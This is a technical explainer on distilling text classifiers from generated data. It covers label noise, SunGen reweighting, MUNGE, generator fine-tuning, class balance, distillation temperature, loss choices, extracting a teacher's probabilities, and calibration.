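Relabelling the synthetic images lowered accuracy in two of Landolsi and Kahl's other tests. When the teacher was a weaker network with the same design as the student, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.7%. In a test with images from a different generator and a student of only 113,000 parameters, even the strong teacher's labels lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 64.0%. Landolsi and Kahl used only five small classification problems and did not tune the settings for the smallest student. Still, their results suggest that relabelling helps only if the teacher's labels are more accurate than the ones they replace, and that even this may not be enough.

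### Memorisation and the SunGen method

A network with enough capacity can memorise the wrong labels of individual texts, which is worse than learning the noisy probabilities. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained the LSTM on synthetic reviews. Its accuracy on the training set kept rising, but after a few passes through the data its accuracy on real reviews began to fall.

Cross-entropy encourages memorisation because it heavily penalises confident disagreement with a label. If the student gives the labelled class a probability of 0.01, the gradient pushing up that class's logit has a magnitude of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. This strong correction is useful when the student is wrong, but when the label is wrong it pushes the student to learn the error.

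Some losses tolerate wrong labels better. Gao and colleagues used reverse cross-entropy, which for a hard label is a constant times one minus the student's probability for that class. For any prediction, this loss adds up to the same total $C$ over all the possible labels. With two classes and symmetric noise, the expected loss on noisy labels is then

$$(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{right}} + \tau\,(C - L_{\text{right}}) = (1-2\tau)\,L_{\text{right}} + \tau C,$$

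where $L_{\text{right}}$ is the loss on the correct label. Noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, but the best student stays the same. The drawback is slow learning. In the example above, this loss pushes the logit by only about 0.01, up to the constant factor, so the student also learns little from correct examples that it gets badly wrong.

Gao and colleagues' method, SunGen, uses each loss for a different job. The student trains with cross-entropy, while the robust loss determines how much each training example counts:

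1. Give each of a million synthetic examples a weight of 0.5.
2. Train the student for one pass with cross-entropy, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.
3. Measure the student's reverse cross-entropy on a validation set of synthetic examples.
4. Estimate how a small change in each weight would affect that validation loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 fifty times, then draw a smaller training set that favours high weights and train the final student on it in the ordinary way.

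Training on a mislabelled review makes the student worse at predicting the validation labels, most of which are correct, so the review's weight tends to fall. Human labels aren't necessary, and a version that used 1,000 human-labelled examples for validation did no better overall.

With 200,000 training examples, SunGen raised the LSTM's average accuracy over eight tasks from 74.4% to 81.6%, and DistilBERT's from 83.2% to 86.0%. On IMDb, an LSTM trained on 20,000 selected reviews did better than one trained on the full set of one million without weighting. The method also raised DistilBERT's accuracy on sentence-pair tasks, for example from 57.0% to 62.8% on RTE.

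The LSTM's gain on IMDb, from 71.5% to 84.1%, may overstate the benefit of reweighting. Ye and colleagues had reported 79.8% for an LSTM trained on the same number of GPT-2 reviews without reweighting. They used a tenth of the synthetic data to choose which version of the model to keep, whereas Gao and colleagues trained for a fixed five passes. Stopping before the student memorises the labels may therefore give much of the same benefit, though other differences between the set-ups could also explain the gap.

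SunGen's weights reflect more than whether a label is right. They tracked label correctness well on IMDb, where a RoBERTa-large classifier agreed with fewer than 5% of the labels on the 10,000 lowest-weighted reviews. But on Amazon and Yelp reviews, the classifier agreed with the selected labels about four to five points less often than with the unselected ones, and the LSTM still improved by about four points. Gao and colleagues suggest that SunGen also discards easy, redundant examples and keeps harder ones, which the RoBERTa-large classifier more often gets wrong.

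SunGen's proof does not cover ambiguous texts when the classes have different error rates. In that case it requires a classifier that fits the clean data perfectly, which is impossible if the correct label is uncertain. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.05$, the review with a true probability of 0.60 is still labelled "negative" more often than "positive", so the robust loss also favours the wrong answer.

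### Simpler ways to keep the generated labels

Gao and colleagues compared SunGen with several simpler remedies, using the LSTM and 200,000 examples. Confidence filtering trains a model on the noisy data and keeps the examples whose labels had the highest average predicted probability during training. Co-teaching trains two networks, each on examples for which the other has a low loss. Label smoothing moves a little of each hard label's probability to the other classes, so that the student is never trained to give one class a probability of 1. Temporal ensembling uses the average of the student's predictions from earlier passes as additional targets.

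| Method | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.5 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Confidence filtering | 80.0 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| Co-teaching | 72.6 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Label smoothing | 73.2 | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| Temporal ensembling | 74.1 | 81.4 | 85.8 |
| SunGen | 84.1 | 84.2 | 89.1 |

Confidence filtering helped on IMDb, where many labels were wrong, but did considerable damage on Amazon and Yelp, where most were right. A filter cannot easily distinguish a wrong label from a difficult example. When Gao and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in SST-2, the losses on correctly and incorrectly labeled examples overlapped heavily. If few labels are wrong, filtering mostly removes difficult examples that the student needs. Label smoothing and temporal ensembling keep every example and gave small but consistent gains.

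With a million examples, training the student directly with the robust loss raised accuracy on IMDb from 78.3% to 81.9% but lowered it by about one point on each of the other two datasets. SunGen did better on all three. These comparisons come from the paper that introduced SunGen, and some of the competing methods normally rely on a clean validation set, which was not available here.

All these methods either reduce the influence of a mislabelled text or discard it. A teacher can instead correct its label, which matters most when the generator rarely produces one of the classes. However, a teacher requires another source of knowledge, such as human labels or a stronger language model, whereas SunGen needs only the generated text. Gao and colleagues did not include a relabelling teacher in their comparison.

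### Where generated labels were good enough

Conditioning labels can still be a good choice when the alternative is a small human-labelled dataset. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on 200,000 synthetic examples sometimes scored higher than those trained on human-labelled data. On SST-2, with 6,900 human-labelled sentences, the LSTM scored 78.4% with synthetic data and 76.3% with human data. On RTE, with 2,500 human-labelled pairs, both the LSTM (58.9% against 54.9%) and DistilBERT (59.9% against 58.1%) scored higher with synthetic data.

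The RTE results are weak evidence, because none of these students did much better than guessing. The test set has only 277 pairs, so DistilBERT's advantage is about five pairs. The SST-2 result is more convincing, but it depends on the student. DistilBERT had already learned English well in pretraining and made better use of the human-labelled sentences, so it did better with human data.

When human labels were plentiful, classifiers trained on synthetic data were less accurate than those trained on human-labelled data. On IMDb, DistilBERT scored 84.3% when trained on synthetic data and 87.2% when trained on 25,000 human-labelled reviews. The gap was far wider on QNLI. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy generally kept rising as they added synthetic text, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

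These students had no real labelled data, unlike RoBERTa-base in He and colleagues' experiment. RoBERTa-base had already reached 78.8% on RTE from the same 2,500 human-labelled pairs, and adding conditioning labels lowered its score. Labels that are right two-thirds of the time can still improve a student that would otherwise be close to guessing.

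## How to generate unlabelled text for a task

If a teacher will label the text afterwards, the generator only has to produce inputs that resemble those the student will classify in use, without matching a requested class. Researchers worked on this problem for tabular data long before language models could write usable text.

### MUNGE: mixing similar examples

When Bucilă and colleagues needed synthetic inputs for their ensembles to label in 2006, they used a procedure called MUNGE. It starts from a table with one row per example and one column per attribute, and makes new rows by mixing similar old ones. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post, gives code for numerical attributes:

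1. Rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1, and copy the table.
2. For each row in the copy, find the most similar other row.
3. Go through the attributes one at a time. With probability $p$, swap the two rows' values, and otherwise leave them alone.
4. Add noise to each swap by drawing a row's new value from a normal distribution centred on the other row's old value. The standard deviation is the difference between the two old values divided by a constant $s$.
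5. Repeat with fresh copies of the table until there are enough new rows.

Suppose two similar films have budgets of 0.40 and 0.60 on the rescaled axis, and $s$ is 2. After a swap, the first film's budget comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and the second's from one with mean 0.40, both with standard deviation 0.10.

Swapping values only between similar rows keeps the combinations plausible. A small film can take the budget of another small film, but not that of a blockbuster. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) reports that Bucilă and colleagues also tried a naive Bayes generator, which largely ignores how attributes depend on one another, and that it did worse.

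The results depend heavily on $p$ and $s$. A higher $p$ changes more of each row, and a higher $s$ keeps the new values closer to the neighbour's. In *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) tried 12 combinations on every dataset and kept the one whose student did best on validation data.

Fakoor and colleagues also observe that MUNGE resembles a few steps of Gibbs sampling, a method that redraws one attribute at a time from its distribution given all the others. MUNGE estimates this distribution from nearby rows, whereas their own method uses a neural network. Each round of redraws moves a new row further from the real row it started as, which increases diversity. But the network's estimates are imperfect, so the new rows eventually resemble real data less. Across 30 datasets, students trained on data from one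 round were slightly better on average than those trained on data from ten.

A bound that Fakoor and colleagues prove shows why both properties matter. Let $p$ now be the distribution of real inputs and $q$ the distribution of synthetic ones, and measure the disagreement between student and teacher on a scale from 0 to 1. For a student trained on $m$ synthetic inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

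$$D_p \le \hat{D}_q + \sqrt{\frac{V-\log\delta}{m}} + \lVert p-q\rVert_1.$$

Here $D_p$ is the average disagreement on real inputs, $\hat{D}_q$ is the average on the synthetic training inputs, and $V$ is larger for more flexible students. More synthetic data shrinks the middle term but not the last one, which is the distance between the real and synthetic input distributions. That distance can be as large as 2, so the bound is too loose to predict how well a student will do.

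A learned generator may not always beat MUNGE. Liu and colleagues' generator beat it on three tabular datasets, even when they tuned MUNGE's settings on the test data. In a larger comparison by Fakoor and colleagues, a different generator of the same general type did worse than MUNGE on average. Fakoor and colleagues note that it is hard to control how closely such a generator's output follows the real data, whereas with a Gibbs sampler you can control this by stopping earlier.

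### Fine-tuning a generator on the inputs alone

A sentence has no columns to swap. Tang and colleagues instead treated a task's inputs as a sample from a distribution over texts, and trained a language model to approximate that distribution. For a text made of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the model's probability is

$$g(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} g(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

so drawing the tokens one after another produces a new text from $g$. He and colleagues used much the same recipe:

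1. Remove the labels from the task's training data and keep the inputs.
2. If each input is a pair of sentences, join them with a separator token to make one continuous text.
3. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on these texts.
4. Give the model a start token and nothing else, and sample until it produces an end token.
5. Discard duplicates and malformed texts, such as a "pair" with only one sentence.
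6. Repeat with different random seeds until there is enough text for the teacher to label.

He and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each task and used the version that did best on held-out data. Pretraining was essential, and they describe training a generator from scratch on such small datasets as hopeless. They discarded the roughly 10% of samples that had the wrong number of sentences, but applied no other quality filter. They generated up to 40 times as much text as the original dataset contained, which for RTE meant about 100,000 pairs from 2,500. They stopped there because of limited computing power, and expected more text to help further. Tang and colleagues generated 800,000 sentences for every task, whatever the size of the original dataset.

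The recipe doesn't specify a class, but the generator still produces text from both classes because the real inputs contain both. For example, one real SST-2 phrase praises some films as more deeply thought through than most. GPT-2 generated "is about as well-thought as the idea of a bad hair day", which was among the generated texts most similar to that phrase, but the teacher labelled it negative.

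When the input is a pair of sentences, the generator also has to learn how the second relates to the first. On a task about duplicate questions, GPT-2 paired "Is the Iq test an effective way to measure intelligence?" with "How do IQ tests work?" This is a realistic input, since people ask related but different questions. The teacher labelled the two as duplicates, which is doubtful, but that is a fault in the label rather than the text.

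A teacher also changes which sampling method is best. In pipeline A, more random sampling made the text more varied but less likely to match its label. With a teacher, a review that drifts from praise to complaint still gets a suitable label, so the developer can use more randomness as long as the text looks like a film review. He and colleagues sampled only from the k most probable tokens, while Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Liang (2020), in *Generation-Distillation for Efficient Natural Language Understanding in Low-Data Settings*, sampled from all tokens. Neither paper compares the two methods.

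### Copies of the real examples

A generator fine-tuned on very little text may reproduce it. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on 100 real examples per class, for tasks such as sorting encyclopedia entries by topic. They found that more than one pass through the data made the model memorise much of it. Tang and colleagues also used a single pass.

Generated texts that copy training examples do little for distillation, because the teacher has usually trained on the same examples and may just return their labels. The developer has to compare the generated texts with the training data as well as remove duplicates within the generated set, since a text can appear only once in that set and still be a copy of a training example.

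Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues compared a few generated samples with the real texts whose vocabulary was most similar, giving rare words more weight. One generated entry had copied the name of a Syrian village, Ain Dara, from the real data but gave it a new description. The description was wrong, but the entry may still be good training text for topic classification. It mentioned Syria, Turkey and nearby localities, which could help a student learn what entries about villages look like.

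### Variety and class balance in Tang and colleagues' data

Tang and colleagues compared text from two fine-tuned generators, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, with the real training data, sentences from IMDb reviews, and edited training sentences. To make the edited sentences, they masked 10% of the words and replaced another 10% with random words of the same part of speech. They measured variety by taking batches the size of the original dataset and calculating the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

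| Source of the text | Unique sequences, SST-2 | Unique sequences, CoLA | Unique sequences, MRPC | Positives per negative, CoLA | Positives per negative, MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 20% | 64% | 64% | 2.38 | 2.07 |
| GPT-2 | 77% | 88% | 82% | 2.71 | 0.41 |
| Transformer-XL | 76% | 87% | 82% | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Edited training data | 44% | 69% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| IMDb sentences | 65% | 65% | – | 8.35 | – |

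The generated text was more varied than the real data on every task, but variety is a poor measure of quality. Random strings of words would score close to 100% for variety, and one Transformer-XL sample contains the phrase "plot of irony and irony". The real SST-2 data also scores unusually low because many of its training examples are overlapping phrases from the same sentences.

Generated text can also have different class ratios from the real data. In MRPC, where "positive" means that two sentences have the same meaning, 67% of the real pairs are positive, compared with 29% of the pairs GPT-2 generated and 20% of those Transformer-XL generated. Tang and colleagues suggest that pairs of similar sentences are harder to generate, much as sentences that follow from a passage were harder to generate for RTE.

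Class balance matters even when a small student trains on a teacher's soft predictions, because the student can't reproduce those predictions accurately on every text. If most of its training pairs don't match, it will learn to imitate the teacher best on those and less well on the matching pairs it will often see in use. Class balance would not matter to an ideal student, which would reproduce the teacher's predictions on every text.

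The developer could restore the balance after the teacher has labelled the text, but this would waste more than half of the generated pairs. At GPT-2's ratio, about 233,000 of 800,000 pairs match. To return to 2.07 matching pairs for every non-matching one, the developer would have to discard about 455,000 of the 567,000 non-matching pairs.

Class prompts can help control the mix of classes even if the developer throws their labels away. Suppose that 75% of the pairs match when the prompt asks for a matching pair, and 5% match when it asks for a non-matching one. If a share $w$ of the prompts ask for matching pairs, the share that actually match is $0.75w + 0.05(1-w)$. Setting $w$ to 0.89 gives 67%, the same as in the real data, even though the requested class would be the wrong label for about 23% of the pairs.

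Liu and colleagues' generator similarly receives a class, drawn at its frequency in the real data, and the teacher then labels the result. For text, the benefit of requesting a class is plausible but unproven, since it made almost no difference in He and colleagues' relabelling experiment, even on MRPC.

### Prompts, rewrites and real text

Fine-tuning is only one way to make text resemble a task's inputs. The table compares it with the main alternatives.

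| Method | What keeps the text close to the task | Where variety comes from | Risk of copying real examples | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on inputs | All the real inputs | Random sampling | Grows with repeated passes | Hard to control |
| Prompting with examples | The examples in the prompt | Changing the examples | Moderate | Depends on the examples |
| Prompting by class or attribute | The written description | Changing the attributes | Low | Partly controllable |
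| Rewriting real text | One real text per output | Different wordings | High | Usually close to the real data |
| Retrieving real text | The choice of corpus | The corpus | Low | Set by the corpus |

Prompting with examples needs very little real data. He et al. tried it with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model needed at least four labelled examples in the prompt to produce valid new ones. To limit errors, they based every new example only on the four originals, not on earlier output, but some of the new examples were still poor. They also had GPT-J write the labels, and they used the examples in a longer prompt instead of training a student on them, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method suits distillation.

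If the prompt always contains the same four reviews, the output is likely to stay close to them. A developer with 100 real reviews can choose four of them in 3.9 million ways, which is enough to use a different set for every prompt. By choosing the examples, the developer also gets some control over the class balance without naming a class.

A prompt can instead describe the text. *UniGen* tests how specific the description should be. The usual prompt specifies a movie review with a given sentiment, while UniGen's specifies only a "text" with that sentiment. Text generated with the broader prompt can train a single classifier to handle films, restaurants and electronics, but that classifier generally did worse in each domain than classifiers trained on text written for that domain.

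UniGen also discards the requested label. GPT-2, which wrote the text, then scores it for each sentiment, and these scores become a soft label. UniGen drops the text if the highest probability is below a threshold. This removes some off-topic or garbled text, but also ambiguous text. For example, if GPT-2 gave the film review about the twenty good minutes a probability of 0.70 for "negative", as the teacher did earlier, a threshold of 0.8 would exclude it. A student trained on the remaining texts would see few examples of mixed opinions.

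More recent prompts often specify several attributes at once. The aspects and sentiments in Aperstein and Apartsin's course-review prompts allow 32,550 combinations, not counting variations in tone or hedging. The reviews often failed to express the requested sentiments, which is a serious problem if those sentiments are used as labels. A teacher would label the reviews based on their text instead, although the mix of sentiments would still differ from what the developer planned.

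Different prompts can still produce similar texts, so it helps to remove near-duplicates, as Lago and colleagues did. Removing only exact duplicates, as He and colleagues did, would leave reviews that differ by a word or two.

Rewriting real text keeps it close to the task but limits its variety. He et al. tested word substitution and back-translation, in which one system translates a sentence into German and another translates it back. They made about 40 new sentences from each real one. Both methods helped students less than text from a fine-tuned generator did. Back-translation also suits a task like CoLA poorly, because a fluent translation system will tend to correct the ungrammatical sentences that the student needs to train on.

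Retrieved text is fluent and new to the teacher, but it rarely has the same mix of classes as the task. When Tang and colleagues used IMDb sentences for CoLA, they had 8.35 acceptable sentences for every unacceptable one, compared with 2.38 in the real data. Film reviewers seldom make the kinds of grammatical errors that linguists invent to test a theory.

### Searching for text that helps the student

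All of these methods are meant to reproduce the task's inputs in general, but a developer may get more from text that targets a student's weaknesses. Xue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOGETS*, automated this targeting for a company's support tickets. The 39,100 real messages fell into 15 classes, the smallest with only 180. The existing classifier recognised only a third of the test messages in that class.

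In earlier work, people looked at plots of the data for clusters of misclassified messages, then picked real training messages as examples for a language model to imitate. Xue and colleagues' system chooses the examples by trial and error. For each candidate set of examples, all from one class, GPT-3.5 writes similar messages. The system adds these to the training data, retrains the classifier and measures the change in its performance on a set of test messages. It keeps the candidate set that gave the best classifier.

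Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they tested three search strategies:

- A sliding window moves across a two-dimensional plot of the messages and picks random examples from each square.
- A hierarchical version starts with large squares and searches the promising ones again with smaller squares.
- A genetic algorithm starts with many sets of examples, which can come from anywhere on the plot, and repeatedly recombines and alters them.

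None of the three was best throughout, so the final system chooses a strategy according to the characteristics of the class.

This approach measures whether the text improves the classifier, whereas fidelity and diversity are only indirect signs of that. But it requires retraining the classifier for every attempt. That is practical for Xue and colleagues' classifier, which is built from decision trees, but much less so for a neural network with millions of parameters. Repeated testing can also favour examples that happen to suit one set of test messages, so Xue and colleagues kept another 20% of the data out of the search for a final test.

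A developer who has a teacher can find weaknesses by running the teacher and student on newly generated text and collecting the cases where they disagree. These cases can then serve as examples for the next round of generation. This method needs no human labels and no retraining for each candidate set.

Searching for texts on which the student and teacher disagree also finds the teacher's mistakes. Suppose they disagree on 10,000 of 100,000 texts in a two-class task. If the teacher is wrong on 5,000 of the 100,000, and the student is right on 2,000 of those, the teacher is wrong in 20% of the disagreements but only 5% of the texts overall. Training on the disagreements alone would give the student four times the usual rate of wrong labels, so it is safer to mix these texts with ordinary generated text.

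## How to collect a teacher's probabilities and train on them

A student can train on human-labelled examples and generated text at the same time. He and colleagues combine the two in one loss:

$$\ell = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim L}\,H(y, f(x)) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim g}\,H(h(\tilde{x}), f(\tilde{x})).$$

The first term is the average cross-entropy between the student's prediction $f(x)$ and the human label $y$ over the labelled set $L$. The second is the average cross-entropy between the student's prediction $f(\tilde{x})$ and the teacher's prediction $h(\tilde{x})$ over texts $\tilde{x}$ from the generator $g$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training on the labelled set, and setting $\lambda = 0$ trains the student only to match the teacher.

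In their distillation runs, He and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.2$, or one real example for every four synthetic ones. That mix did best on their development data. They had 40 times as many synthetic texts as real ones, so each real example counted ten times as much as a synthetic one. A developer can get the same effect without an explicit weight by putting 8 real and 32 synthetic examples in every batch of 40.

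The loss includes the real labels because a student can minimise the second term by copying all the teacher's mistakes. Hinton and colleagues add that a small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. They applied both losses to the same inputs, and generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's predictions. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that image classifiers kept improving as the weight on a well-trained teacher's predictions rose, even when the correct labels had no weight at all. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how good the teacher is, and a developer has to choose it using human-labelled validation data.

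### One review, three possible labels

Suppose the generator was asked for a positive review but wrote a clearly negative one. The student currently gives it 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. As in the earlier comparison of pipelines, the effect on each logit depends on the student's probability minus the target, which is the gradient of the cross-entropy:

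$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit. The table compares this review with an ambiguous one, also written for the "positive" prompt, to which the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The last column shows what the student's probability for "positive" would be if a single step subtracted the gradient from the logits.

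| Review | Label | Target (positive, negative) | Gradient | "Positive" after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Conditioning | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.77 |
| Negative | Teacher, hard | (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.31 |
| Negative | Teacher, soft | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.36 |
| Ambiguous | Conditioning | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.77 |
| Ambiguous | Teacher, hard | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.77 |
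| Ambiguous | Teacher, soft | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.58 |

(In practice, a step changes the student's weights, which affects its logits on other texts too.)

For the negative review, training on the conditioning label increases the student's error, while training on either the teacher's hard label or its probabilities reduces the error by a similar amount. For the ambiguous review, the teacher's hard label matches the conditioning label, so relabelling changes nothing unless the developer also keeps the probabilities.

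The hard label is also unstable for ambiguous text. If the teacher had given this review 0.45 for "positive" instead of 0.55, the first number in the gradient would have changed from −0.4 to 0.6 under the hard label, but only from 0.05 to 0.15 under the soft one. Whether the soft label trains a better student has to be tested experimentally.

### Temperature

Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

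$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature $T = 1$, but 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 2$. The teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the finished student uses $T = 1$.

Raising the temperature makes very small probabilities count in training. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher assigns a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio between the two is informative, but probabilities this small barely affect the cross-entropy. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes, a temperature of 5 would change the probabilities to about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01.

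A student that can match the teacher exactly would learn the same thing at any temperature. If its distribution matches the teacher's at one temperature, the differences between its logits equal the teacher's, so the two distributions match at every temperature. For a student that can't match the teacher exactly, a higher temperature puts more emphasis on matching the teacher's logits, including those of unlikely classes.

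A higher temperature also shrinks the gradient, which is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. The difference $q_i - p_i$ shrinks too, roughly in proportion to $1/T$, because both distributions become flatter. Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft loss by $T^2$ to offset both effects. For the negative review, the gradient on the "positive" logit changes as follows.

| $T$ | Student | Teacher | Gradient | Gradient × $T^2$ |
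|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Without the factor, raising $T$ from 1 to 4 would reduce the weight of this soft prediction relative to the real labels to less than a tenth of what it was, as if the developer had also raised $\lambda$. If the student trains on soft predictions alone, the factor only rescales the whole loss, and changing the learning rate can have the same effect.

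Advice on which temperature to use conflicts. In their digit experiment, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units per layer, but temperatures from 2.5 to 4 were clearly better for a student with only 30. They suggest that a very small student does better if it ignores the most negative logits.

Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tested nine temperatures from 1 to 40 on image classifiers. Temperatures of 10 or more worked well, but only with long training and a teacher whose general pretraining had already covered the classes. For teachers trained from scratch, $T = 1$ was often best. Training with AdamW, a common optimiser (the algorithm that updates the student's weights), was much less sensitive to temperature than training with plain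 stochastic gradient descent. None of the seven newer methods they tested consistently beat the original recipe of one fixed temperature and KL divergence.

Work on language models points to lower temperatures. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested values from 0.5 to 10 and reports that $T = 1$ was best for every student size. According to *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), most language-model distillation methods leave the temperature at 1. Those students predict the next token, though, and a sentence can have many valid continuations, while a review usually has one right class.

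None of these experiments used a small text classifier. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer and no others to rank it against, so there is less reason to expect a high temperature to help than with 60 classes. It seems sensible to start at $T = 1$, the temperature He and colleagues' loss effectively uses, and then try 2 and 4 on validation data.

### KL divergence or squared error

Another option is to skip the softmax and minimise the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's logits. Hinton and colleagues show that this is nearly the same as using a very high temperature. If each model's logits for an input average zero and there are $N$ classes, the gradient at high temperature is approximately

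$$\frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the student's logit and $v_i$ the teacher's. Kim and colleagues point out that the student's logits need not average zero. The high-temperature loss leaves their average free to drift, while squared error fixes it.

In Kim and colleagues' main test, on photographs in 100 classes, a student scored 72.7% without a teacher. With KL divergence it scored 72.9% at $T = 1$, 74.2% at $T = 3$ and 75.2% at $T = 20$. Squared error gave 75.5%, almost the same as KL divergence in the limit of infinite temperature.

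However, squared error did worst when the teacher was poor. With a teacher that had trained only briefly and got 54% of its own training images right, the student scored 49.2% with squared error and 52.1% with KL divergence at $T = 0.5$. Temperatures of 1 or below were also best when the teacher had trained on randomly corrupted labels. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the student scored 75.8% with squared error and 76.3% without a teacher.

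A likely reason is that squared error penalizes a given difference in logits equally at any probability. With two classes, moving a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 takes the same change in logits as moving it from 0.50 to 0.91. The first change hardly matters for classification, and the teacher's training barely constrains such extreme values, so they may be mostly noise. KL divergence at a low temperature seems the safer default for generated text, on which the teacher's accuracy is uncertain.

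The developer can use squared error without access to the teacher's logits, as long as they have a probability for every class. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, which the developer can remove by subtracting the average logarithm from each one. For the teacher's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, this gives −1.10 and 1.10. This method fails if any probability is exactly zero.

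Many recent methods for distilling language models reverse the KL divergence, so that it averages over the student's distribution instead of the teacher's. The reversed version is a poor choice for a classifier that should produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose the student can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of review, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 of being positive. The ordinary KL divergence is lowest when the student gives both the average, 0.745, while the reversed version is lowest at 0.91.

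### Getting probabilities out of a teacher

A fine-tuned classifier is the simplest teacher because its softmax gives a probability for every class in one pass. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues used BERT-large this way, and He and colleagues used RoBERTa-large. Saving the logits is best because the developer can then change the temperature without rerunning the teacher.

Fine-tuning the teacher for too long can make its probabilities less useful for training a student. In Frank and Davis's experiments, longer fine-tuning pushed the teacher's predictions towards hard labels and evened out the small probabilities of the wrong classes, and students trained on them performed worse.

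With several teachers, the developer can average either their probabilities or their logits. If one teacher assigns "positive" a probability of 0.90 and another assigns it 0.50, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging the logits gives 0.75, because averaging logits gives more weight to the more confident teacher.

An entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows from another, so it can classify text without being trained on the task. The developer can pair a review with "This review is positive" and then with "This review is negative", and apply a softmax to the two entailment scores to get a probability for each class. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to sort requests to an AI system into 60 kinds of task, such as debugging or code review. It paired each request with "The user's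 task is" followed by the name of a class. The model has to run once for every class, so labelling 100,000 requests takes six million runs.

A developer can ask a chat model to answer with a class name, then read the probabilities it gave to the possible first tokens of the answer. The developer should choose class names that start with different tokens and add together the probabilities of variants such as "Negative" and "negative". Suppose the totals are 0.62 for "negative", 0.18 for "positive" and 0.20 for everything else, such as "mixed" or "The". Dividing the first two by their sum gives a soft prediction of 0.775 and 0.225. If a lot of probability falls outside the class names, the prompt probably needs work.

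*Learning with Less* (Li, Nag and colleagues, 2024) took probabilities over the class names from LLaMA, an open language model. On sentences from medical papers, LLaMA's answers were generally more accurate when its highest probability was higher. Li and colleagues used that probability to select and weight examples, but trained the student on hard labels.

If the interface returns only text, the developer can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 18 of 20 answers are "negative", the estimated probability of "negative" is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.07. With 100 answers the standard error falls to 0.03, at five times the cost. The model has to sample at its normal temperature, because at zero it would give nearly the same answer every time.

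Fewer answers per text may be enough. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, prove that targets sampled at random from a teacher's distribution give the same gradient, on average, as the full distribution. The sampling errors tend to cancel out over many texts. If generated text is cheap and calls to the teacher are expensive, it may be better to label 20,000 texts once each than 1,000 texts 20 times. However, a student that trains on the same texts repeatedly may memorise the individual answers.

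Counting also suits models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes "negative", its reasoning has usually already reached that conclusion, so the probability of that token will be close to 1 even for an ambiguous review. Repeated runs can show whether the reasoning leads to different conclusions.

The last resort is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes one call and works with any interface, but the model generates its answer as it would any other text. The answers may cluster at round figures such as 90%, and nothing ensures that they match how often the model is right. A developer who uses them needs to check them against human labels.

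### Calibration and bias

A teacher is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When it gives its top class a probability of 0.9, that class should be correct about 90% of the time. To measure this, a developer groups human-labelled texts by the teacher's confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If the teacher has 95% confidence and 85% accuracy on 100 texts, and 65% confidence and 65% accuracy on another 100, its expected calibration error is 5%.

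An easy way to reduce the teacher's overconfidence is to divide its logits by a constant chosen on the labelled texts. For two classes, a constant of 1.7 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.85. This constant works like a distillation temperature, but it is applied only to the teacher, so it changes the probabilities the student learns. A distillation temperature is applied to both models and leaves the ideal student as confident as the teacher. The labelled texts should be ones the teacher has not trained on, and preferably generated ones, since the teacher will be labelling generated text.

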